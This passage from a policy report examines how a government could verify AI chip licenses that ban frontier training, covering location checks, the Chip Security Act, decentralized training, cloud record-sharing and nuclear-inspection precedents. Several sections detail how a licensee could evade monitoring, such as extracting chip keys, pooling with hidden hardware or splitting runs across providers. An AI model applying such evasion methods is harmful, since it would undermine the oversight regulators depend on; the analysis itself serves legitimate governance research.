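- Avellar and Grunewald note that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage, before anyone has deployed the chips.

Researchers designed these checks to catch chips crossing borders, but verifying a training ban requires locating chips more precisely. Moving a chip from a monitored hall to a secret one 20 kilometers away changes the round-trip time by about 0.2 milliseconds over fiber, which ordinary variation in network delay can hide. A timed reply can therefore show that the chip is still in roughly the right region even while the licensee uses it in a building that inspectors have never seen.

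Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighboring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This could expose the removal of a few servers from a monitored hall, which a landmark server hundreds of kilometers away would probably miss. But it wouldn't show where the systems are, so the owner could move the whole group at once without being detected.

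### What location checks would cost

CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software do not meet the security criterion, and neither do electronic location methods other than timed replies. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an operator can stage a video tour or generate the footage with AI.

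CSET recommends a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Two years earlier, IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

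CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that met its criteria, physical inspections and timed replies. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result may not carry over to a license that bans training, because the simulation counts only diverted chips. An inspector who opens a server can also read its snapshot log, look for tampering and check its network cables.

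The cost and security of signing depend largely on where it takes place. According to R Street's account of the CSET report, signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure, while signing in new hardware is most secure but doesn't help with chips already in use. CSET prefers firmware, which can be updated on existing chips. R Street objects that giving the chip's protected area a network connection exposes it to new attacks, which could endanger the customer data it protects. A licensee could raise the same objection to a foreign verifier, and would want to inspect the update before installing it.

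### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. Nvidia announced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically.

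On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It lets those customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that the company would continue its own visits to customer sites.

That is as many chips as the example fleet has, but a small part of what Nvidia has sold. The requirement also leaves out licensees that aren't neoclouds, such as a state body or an internet company that uses its own chips. The most useful version for a verifier would send it each signed reply directly, so that the customer couldn't choose which chips to report. When Reuters asked earlier whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not say, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately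 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

Congress may make a check like this compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The options include timed replies and "periodic on-site audits or inventories."

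The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the audits would suit sites with no outside connection. Rehman objects that periodic audits aren't necessarily random, so an operator might have time to prepare for a visit. The Senate bill of 2025 would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

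In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

In early December 2026 the act was still not law. Lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, whose final text was due that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip measures in the defense bill.

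Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, it would help a verifier find chips but not determine how the licensee uses them. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. A license that bans frontier training would need its own terms for monitoring use.

### When the operator can open the machine

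The licensee has the chips in its own building, often for years, and research from 2025 and 2026 shows that an operator with physical access to a machine can defeat some of the protections that attestation relies on. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list resistance to physical attacks by well-resourced groups, possibly including states, as an open problem. They still see value in location checks as a cheap way for an owner to show that it has kept its chips.

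The greatest danger is a copied key. If the licensee extracts the keys from 5,000 chips, one computer in the approved building could answer every challenge meant for them while the chips are used for training elsewhere. The firmware hashes would be correct and the replies would arrive on time, so the verifier would receive 100,000 valid signatures and conclude that no chips were missing.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states, because the chips didn't appear to have been tested extremely rigorously. They expected better-protected chips to take at least two years. As a faster option, they suggested sealing an existing chip and a small security processor in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if opened. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit.

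An enclosure that destroys the chip or erases its key when it detects tampering protects against forgery, but the chip can then no longer prove its identity. The verifier has to send someone to find out whether it failed by accident. Seals that only record tampering also require a visit, but they leave the chip working, so an inspector can examine the damage and the chip together.

Physical spot checks can also expose copied keys. An inspector chooses a chip at random, disconnects its server from the network and sends a challenge to that chip's key through the usual remote channel. If a reply comes, another device has the key. The inspector then connects the verifier's own equipment directly to the chip, asks for a signature and compares the key with the registry. This ties the electronic identity to a physical object, which a remote check can't do.

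Scher and Thiergart's low-tech alternative relies less on keys. Inspectors count the chips at declared sites and check a random sample, while cameras and perimeter controls ensure that no chip leaves between visits. If the cameras and perimeter are reliable, a chip that stops responding must still be inside. Sites are easier to guard when the chips are concentrated in a few large ones. Aarne proposes combining the chips' signed responses with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders can verify the state of a whole data center. Parts of this system exist, but Aarne says they lack the common standards that a rule or agreement would need.

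A guarded site costs more and is more intrusive than network challenges, and it doesn't reveal what the chips inside are computing. But it gives the power meters, network taps and limiters a fixed set of chips to cover. The verifier then knows least about chips that never entered the site. These may have left the supply chain through routes like the university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment that C4ADS (2026) documents.

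### Accounting for 1,500 silent chips

Suppose the exporter shipped 100,000 chips to the example licensee. After repeated challenges over several days, 98,500 have answered and 1,500 have not. At 40 percent utilization, the silent chips could do

1,500 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

in 90 days. That is less than half of 10^25. At full speed, however, they could do 1.2 × 10^25 in the same time. Even at 40 percent utilization, they would reach 10^25 after 193 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP is out of their reach for practical purposes, since it would take more than two years at full speed. Whether 1,500 silent chips are a serious problem thus depends on the limit in the license and how long the silence lasts.

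Ordinary failures probably don't explain the gap. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, the fleet should lose about 110 chips in 90 days. If the fleet is three years old and nobody has ever removed a dead chip from the registry, failures could account for about 1,350 chips. The date of each chip's last reply would help to distinguish failed chips from ones moved to a secret site, because failed chips would have stopped replying a few at a time, while a cluster that was moved would probably have stopped all at once.

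The verifier asks the licensee to explain every silent chip by serial number, then tests the explanations. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Explanation | Chips | What the verifier finds | Possible work in 90 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | 600 | Seals intact since before the 90 days | None |
| Failed and returned | 350 | Chipmaker has identified each one and held it throughout | None |
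| Destroyed | 50 | Witnessed records from before the 90 days | None |
| At a site with no outside connection | 400 | Inspectors find all 400, but no usage records | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Missing | 100 | Nothing | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

Inspectors have now located 1,400 chips but accounted for the work of only 1,000. The 400 at the isolated site exist and are held by the right party, but they could still have spent the quarter training. Together with the missing 100, they could have performed about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP that inspectors have not accounted for, a third of the original figure.

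At that rate the remaining 500 chips would do 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. At full speed they would do 1.6 × 10^25, so a cautious verifier enforcing a limit of 10^25 could not rule out a prohibited run. It would have to reduce the number of unexplained chips below about 317. Records from the isolated site that the verifier can rerun, or a trustworthy power meter showing that the chips were idle, would be enough. The 100 missing chips would still count against the licensee each quarter until it produced them or proved their destruction.

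## Combining licensed chips with hardware nobody monitors

Suppose the example licensee finds its missing chips and documents every hour of work on all 100,000. One declared job is a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within a limit of 10^26. The licensee then gives the weights to a partner with 10,000 chips unknown to the verifier, and the partner continues the training for 145 days. The finished model has had 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which is over the limit. The licensee's records are accurate and complete for its own chips, but they cover only the first part of the run.

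Pooling means using licensed chips and unmonitored hardware, at once or in turn, to train one model. How easily a verifier can detect pooling depends on what data has to move between the sites.

### Updates, weights or text

Two sites training a model at the same time have to exchange updates until the run ends, but they no longer have to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready and continues without the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single group working in step did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 independent groups. This tolerance for missing sites would also let a licensee withdraw its chips from a shared run while inspectors visit. Snapshot hashes already on the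 chips would still expose the licensee's participation, but a power reading taken during the visit would not.

Passing a partly trained model from one site to the next takes a single transfer. The weights of a 400-billion-weight model fit on one ordinary drive, so the sites need no network connection. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* (2026) is a model that many parties trained in turn. For 70 days, independent participants trained new versions from the best one so far, and a new version replaced the old when it predicted text measurably better. That happened 203 times in 2,163 comparisons. The model has only 10 billion weights, and the participants were competing rather than hiding anything, but the same procedure would let several companies each do a permitted amount of training on one model whose total training exceeds the limit.

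The licensed chips can also generate text that unmonitored hardware trains on. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 machines connected over the internet generated attempts at problems, which were used to train a model of 32 billion weights. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as the training itself. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the training site, or about 6,430 chips for 90 days, and the licensed fleet could do the rest.

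A licensee that uses an approved model to write text for another model to imitate doesn't have to send anything back to the licensed chips, whereas reinforcement learning requires returning the improved weights. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a model of 400 billion weights takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 2 bytes per token, the text takes up 20 TB, about the capacity of one large hard drive.

### Training over slow links

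Low-communication training makes simultaneous pooling possible over ordinary internet connections. DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to simulate cheating, comes from a 2023 paper by Google researchers. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others.
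4. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the shared copy and begin the next round.

If M sites start from weights θ and site m finishes the round with weights θ_m, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)],

and in the simplest version the next round starts from θ − αΔ, where the number α sets how far to move.

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. In SparseLoCo, each site divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers, rounds the 64 largest in each block to 2 bits and sends only those. The site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes eventually get through. For a model of 72 billion weights, this shrinks an update from about 290 GB to 2 GB.

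These savings make training less efficient, because the weights at sites that train alone drift apart, and the average of several good sets of weights can be worse than any one of them. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold loss. Pooling therefore loses little efficiency for a licensee with one or two large partners, but a great deal for one that relies on thousands of small sites.

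Splitting a model across machines, with a few layers on each, lets machines with little memory help train it. The company Pluralis used this approach in *Agora* (2026) to train a model with 8 billion weights over the internet.

Large companies can avoid most of these compromises by laying fiber. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats their multi-site runs as a separate governance problem from training by internet communities. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network could share a run drawing 10 gigawatts. A verifier should notice such a link more easily than a shared run over the public internet, because the cable has to enter the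 licensed building.

### The largest decentralized runs

The largest decentralized training run by computation appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join and leave freely. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 in each round. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

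| Run | Weights | Tokens | Computation | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | about 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 82% |

The last column gives the share of time the chips spent training rather than waiting. Covenant's chips trained for 20 minutes and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so their share was 94.5 percent. That doesn't mean they were 94.5 percent as efficient as a data center, because the column doesn't measure how much the model learned from each calculation.

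The finished model's test scores give some idea of the loss. Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training methods make the comparison imperfect. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and improvements in training text since then may account for much of Covenant's performance. The run therefore shows that the method works with 72 billion weights, but it is much weaker evidence of how much computation the method wastes.

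Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant, but its training run used less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the run as a test of whether the system works. The run split the model across single A100 chips in five US data centers, trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place, and ended after two days because of the cost.

All of these runs are small for a licensee. The example fleet could do Covenant's computation in three hours and twenty minutes. But Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown fivefold a year. If they kept growing at that rate from Covenant's size, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. Epoch AI doubts that open projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, because they will struggle to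 gather enough chips. It expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle. A licensee with 100,000 chips does not have that shortage and may need outside hardware only for the part of a run it wants to keep off its records.

### What hiding a run across small sites would cost

A developer could also avoid licensed chips altogether and spread a training run over many sites, each too small to require registration. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026). The simulation limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the draft treaty on superintelligence. It assumes that the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), as fast as a decent home connection, and that the developer has about two years.

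| Target | Hardware cost | Computation left after losses from splitting | Equivalent ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The smallest case slightly overshoots its target. The third column covers the losses from drift, compression and infrequent exchanges. Rahman subtracts these losses before counting a run as reaching its target, so in the largest case the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to reach its target of 10^26.

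The last column shows a further loss, which arises because small sites have little memory. This limits the size of the model, and a small model gains less and less from additional text. In the largest case, the resulting model is as good as an efficiently designed one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in one data center. Going from the second row to the third multiplies the cost by 124 but the equivalent training by only 3.3. The $3.8 billion would nearly buy the whole example fleet, which could do 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

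Because of these losses, a run can exceed the legal limit without producing a model as dangerous as those the limit is meant to prevent. Under a license that counts every operation, the largest run would be two and a half times over a limit of 10^26 operations, but its model would be no better than one trained normally on about a fifth of that limit. For a limit of 10^25, the hidden run remains a serious threat because it costs less than 1 percent as much as the example fleet and delivers almost two thirds of the value of an ordinary run.

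Some of Rahman's assumptions favor the developer. The simulation assumes the developer has as much fresh text as the run can use, up to tens of trillions of tokens. It also gives the run two years, which fits a world where a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that, at the current pace of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months would do worse than one started later on better hardware. Finishing the same training in that time would take at least five times as many chips.

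Other assumptions work against the developer. Training a small model on extra text has some benefit, because small models take less compute to run afterward. The methods may also improve. The main uncertainty is that Rahman fitted the losses to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman considers it a robust finding that hidden runs can exceed existing limits, but has much less confidence in the exact values above 10^26 FLOP.

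The simulation's limit of 16 chips per site also makes it a poor guide to what a licensee's partner would pay. The partner could put several thousand chips in one building, because few countries require anyone to register a cluster of that size. Rahman estimates that spreading a run of 10^25 FLOP over small sites costs about three times as much as concentrating it, which suggests a cost of roughly $10 million for a partner with one hidden site.

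### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A licensee without a secret partner can rent additional chips instead. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares splitting a training run to the way money launderers divide a large deposit into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit. The customer can run the pieces in sequence, starting each from the previous piece's weights, or run them in parallel and exchange updates, and can also disguise them as other work.

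They propose that cloud providers pool their records, using information most of them already collect:

1. For each job, the provider records the customer's identity, the hardware, the duration, the speed of the links between machines, and the amount of data going in and out. It doesn't look at code or training data.
2. It marks the job as possible training if the total computation, the computing speed or the link speed passes a threshold. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs from 10^24.
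3. The providers, or a regulator, add up each customer's marked jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data.
4. If a total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, someone inspects the jobs.

There is a strong case that the method would catch sequential runs, because dividing a run doesn't change the total computation. Disguise doesn't help a customer much either, since adding fake activity to a job doesn't remove the computation that training needs. But the method will also flag plenty of innocent work. Any large inference service or climate model could pass one of the thresholds, and Seferis and Fist accept this on the grounds that few customers are big enough to need inspecting.

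Parallel runs are the weak point. The one case in which Seferis and Fist say their method would fail is training that needs almost no exchange of data, especially if the pieces can be small. When they wrote, the decentralized experiments they knew of had trained models with at most about a billion weights, and they argued that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a visible pattern. Covenant has since cut communication by a factor of about 4,400 by exchanging data once every 30 steps and compressing it 146-fold.

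Covenant would be hard to find with the suggested thresholds. A participant who stayed for the entire run would have done about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the 10^24 threshold, on as few as eight chips, and uploaded roughly 11 TB over 80 days. A provider could measure that upload, but many businesses move as much data for backups or video. If no single job passes a threshold, the providers have nothing to add up in the third step.

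The thresholds could be lower, but that would cause more false alarms. The other assumptions are harder to fix. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training, but a run made of small pieces can use hundreds of smaller providers. Their method adds up jobs by customer, so a licensee that rents through shell companies appears as several unrelated customers unless the identity checks are good. Their argument is also theoretical, with no trial on real cloud records. It makes a convincing case for sharing records to catch a run split into a few large pieces, but a weak case for sharing them to catch a run split into many small ones.

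### How much unmonitored hardware is within reach

A verifier needs at least a rough idea of how many other chips a licensee could use. Epoch AI's count of almost 300,000 allegedly diverted H100-equivalents is the most direct evidence on smuggled chips. That is about 2 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for all Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips in December 2025. These allegedly diverted chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but 1 percent of them could do 10^25 FLOP in 96 days at 40 percent utilization, and 10 percent could do 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

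Rented chips are a different problem because they are legal and their owners keep records. A data center can serve Chinese companies with 750 H100-class chips before it reaches the November rule's threshold. Those chips could do 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the lower limit. A customer with accounts at 11 such data centers could reach 10^26, ignoring any losses from splitting the work, if nobody recognized the data centers as parts of one system. Customers from other countries can rent more than that without triggering the requirement.

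US export records don't cover chips that other countries design and make, and Epoch AI's figure of 15.7 million leaves out Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. By the figures Rahman uses, Huawei's standard 384-chip system has about the same peak speed as 233 H100s. Fourteen of these systems could match the 3,215 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. Huawei's chips use different software from Nvidia's, but decentralized training can combine different types of chips in one run, so a licensee could use both.

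None of this gives a reliable total for a particular licensee. Plausible totals range from 750 chips, for a company that rents from one unlicensed data center, to about 30,000, for one with access to a tenth of the allegedly diverted chips. Over a year, those chips could perform between just under 10^25 and almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The verifier can narrow the range by looking at the licensee's finances, ownership and cloud contracts. Even 750 outside chips could do nearly all of a 10^25 FLOP training run in a year, leaving the licensed chips a share too small for most checks to detect.

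### Finding a hidden site

Satellite images and power data are better at revealing large sites than small ones. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centers impossible to hide because of their size and electricity use. The example fleet's chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, so it would need a large building, cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, and Rahman expects neither their heat nor their electricity use to reveal them.

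Hidden hardware that could make a prohibited run possible for a licensee probably lies between these extremes. Many commercial data centers use as much power as a site with 3,215 chips, so an image or a utility bill could make a building a candidate but wouldn't show what it computes. Analysts would then need some other reason to suspect it, such as a connection to the licensee or a delivery of servers. Without one, inspectors would have to rely on random visits. Parshall estimates they would need about 24,000 visits a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over tiny sites.

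Supply records are better at revealing large purchases than small ones. A private company in a market economy can hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware without leaving traces at banks and suppliers, and Rahman compares searching for such purchases to anti-money-laundering investigations. The $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to hide in ordinary business spending, and a state can hide larger sums. Records can also show that chips are missing without showing where they went, as in the diversion cases.

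Finding one site may not stop the run or prove that it happened. If each site holds a complete copy of the model, inspectors who get in quickly could recover the weights and identify other sites from the network logs. But with the Google team's method, the remaining sites would keep training without the lost one. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. A site that holds only a few layers of the model is harder to interpret, and Rahman warns that a regulator might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run.

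### What a verifier can do about pooling

Monitoring traffic on the public internet is the least promising remedy. A hidden site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbps of encrypted traffic, well below the average US download speed. Rahman rates such monitoring as very weak against both companies and states. In simulation, slowing connections from 100 Mbps to 10 Mbps raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But limiting everyone's internet to 10 Mbps would be extreme, and a developer willing to buy the chips could pay for a faster connection.

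At a licensed site, the verifier knows which cables to watch. Network taps or a tight bandwidth cap could keep licensed chips from exchanging updates with outside hardware, and guards could look for drives carrying weights. Text is harder to stop because sending it out is the purpose of an inference service. Even under the strictest proposed cap, 125 KB per second per pod, the example fleet's 782 pods could together send out 20 TB of training text in about two and a half days. The verifier would have to check who receives unusually large amounts of text, but buyers can divide their orders among several accounts.

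Lower registration thresholds would make outside hardware more visible. The 2023 US executive order asked for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The example fleet would have been close to that threshold. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is more than 6,000 times lower, and Rahman would tighten it further by also counting memory. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can train a larger model without exceeding a limit based only on speed. Requiring registration above 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. A developer would also need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and each site adds staff who might reveal the run.

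Rahman has more confidence in chip registries with location checks, rating them highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Rahman rates short-notice inspections moderately effective against both. These ratings are judgments rather than test results, and they depend on someone having the authority to impose the measures. A licensing government can apply them to chips it exports from now on. It can't make a foreign country register old chips or chips made by Huawei, but it can refuse to license exports to countries that don't.

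The verifier can more easily add up the unexplained chip time of its own licensees. Suppose ten companies each hold a fleet like the example fleet, and each leaves 1 percent of its chip time unexplained. Each has room for 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is below either limit. Together they have room for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. A verifier that assessed each company separately would certify all ten, even if they had trained one prohibited model together. Adding up the unexplained time requires no new equipment, only the right to combine confidential reports. Assuming that all ten conspired would be unfair to most of them, so the verifier would do better to treat a high total as a reason to look for shared owners, matching dates and traffic between the companies.

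The license can also cap how much computation a fleet may contribute to any model trained partly elsewhere. Exported weights would then need a record of the computation already used to train them, and large deliveries of text would count toward the cap. The right cap depends on how much computation the licensee could add from outside the fleet. If the verifier thinks the licensee has access to no more than 5,000 unmonitored chips, those chips could do 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would have to keep the licensed fleet's possible contribution, including its unexplained time, below 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With 7,928 outside chips, the licensee could do the whole run without its licensed fleet, so no cap could rule it out. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, 793 outside chips would be enough to do the whole run.

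## What inspections and insiders have revealed about undeclared activity

A hidden partner site leaves no trace in a licensee's records. To find one, a verifier depends on inspectors who can go beyond the declared buildings and on insiders who know what their employer is doing. Nuclear verification has relied on both for decades, with mixed results.

### Two conclusions about nuclear material

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium out of bombs. Each year it can reach one of two conclusions about a state. The narrower one is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors support it by counting, measuring and sealing material at the sites the state has listed.

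The IAEA's broader conclusion is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) describes it as confirming peaceful use of declared material with "no indication of undeclared material or activities". Even this, the IAEA's highest level of assurance, is therefore a statement about what inspectors found after looking in the right places.

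To look for undeclared nuclear activity, inspectors need rights that an ordinary safeguards agreement doesn't give them. States grant these rights in an Additional Protocol. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL, traces the protocol to the International Atomic Energy Agency's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. A state with a protocol must report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for uranium particles.

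For 2025, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with a protocol in force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The IAEA gives a full breakdown for 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained peaceful | 75 |
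| Declared material remained peaceful; protocol in force, search for undeclared activity unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material remained peaceful; no protocol in force | 31 |
| No conclusion, because an outdated agreement limits inspectors | 15 |

Only 41 percent of these states had the broader conclusion, so granting access is not enough to obtain it. A chip verifier that promised a finding of "no undeclared training" within a few months of the first shipment would be offering more than the IAEA usually delivers.

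The agency can also decline to reach a conclusion. On January 29, 2026, it told Iran that without reports on the affected facilities and access to check them, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The unverified material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government (2026). Circumstances outside a state's control can also prevent the broader conclusion. In Ukraine, the war kept inspectors from some of the declared material, though they still reached the narrower conclusion.

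A license could likewise make each new shipment depend on a positive conclusion. A licensee that lost access to its own site in a flood would then have to wait, but the government would have no grounds to punish it.

### South Africa: reconstructing fifteen years of production

South Africa signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on September 16, 1991, and declared its nuclear facilities and material the following month. It had been enriching uranium since the 1970s. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much the enrichment plants could have produced before inspections began.

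The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked South Africa's past uranium enrichment. South Africa first offered operating records from its pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors found these insufficient and also obtained nuclear material accounts, records from a second plant, import figures and data on the pilot plant's electricity use from 1980 onward. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many from the mid-1970s had survived. The inspectors checked random samples for consistency and studied periods when output had fluctuated.

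They also calculated a balance for uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a small stream rich in uranium-235 and a large, depleted stream. The amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses.

If the recorded output is too small, some product may be missing. Both plants showed a discrepancy, possibly because the operators had measured the valuable enriched product carefully but had no formal quality control for measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium amounts to 10 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Errors in measuring chip utilization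 cause the same problem in compute accounting.

In September 1992, inspectors reported that they had found "no evidence" that South Africa's declaration of its nuclear facilities and material was incomplete. On March 24, 1993, the country's president announced that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had finished six and made the uranium core for a seventh.

South Africa's declaration of material had apparently been accurate. The weapons program had returned the last of its highly enriched uranium to the civilian nuclear authority on September 6, 1991, ten days before the agreement took effect. The inspectors had come close to discovering what the uranium had been used for, but had not established it. Acting on information they had received, they visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building with a concrete ramp. Their hosts said the air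 force used it for storage and as a workshop, and the inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing. They later learned that South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for underground tests, then abandoned the site.

South Africa is a troubling precedent for a ban on training. Inspectors missed its past weapons program even though their hosts cooperated and let them into every place they asked to see. The inspectors wanted to know what nuclear material the country had, and they could learn much of that from its current stock, whereas a licensing government wants to know what a licensee has done with its chips.

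The follow-up took another year. By September 1993, the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections at individual sites, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Its team examined many thousands of records and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the pilot plant. The discrepancy at that plant shrank enough for the team to find the declared highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have made. The discrepancy at the second plant was still unresolved.

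The weapons program was harder to reconstruct because on March 17 the president had ordered staff to destroy its documents, and they finished the day before the announcement. Inspectors interviewed the main personnel and compared surviving logbooks with lists of dismantled parts. They could also cross-check uranium transfers, because the weapons maker and the civilian authority had each kept records of them. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices.

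### Iraq: missed activity, then a disputed absence

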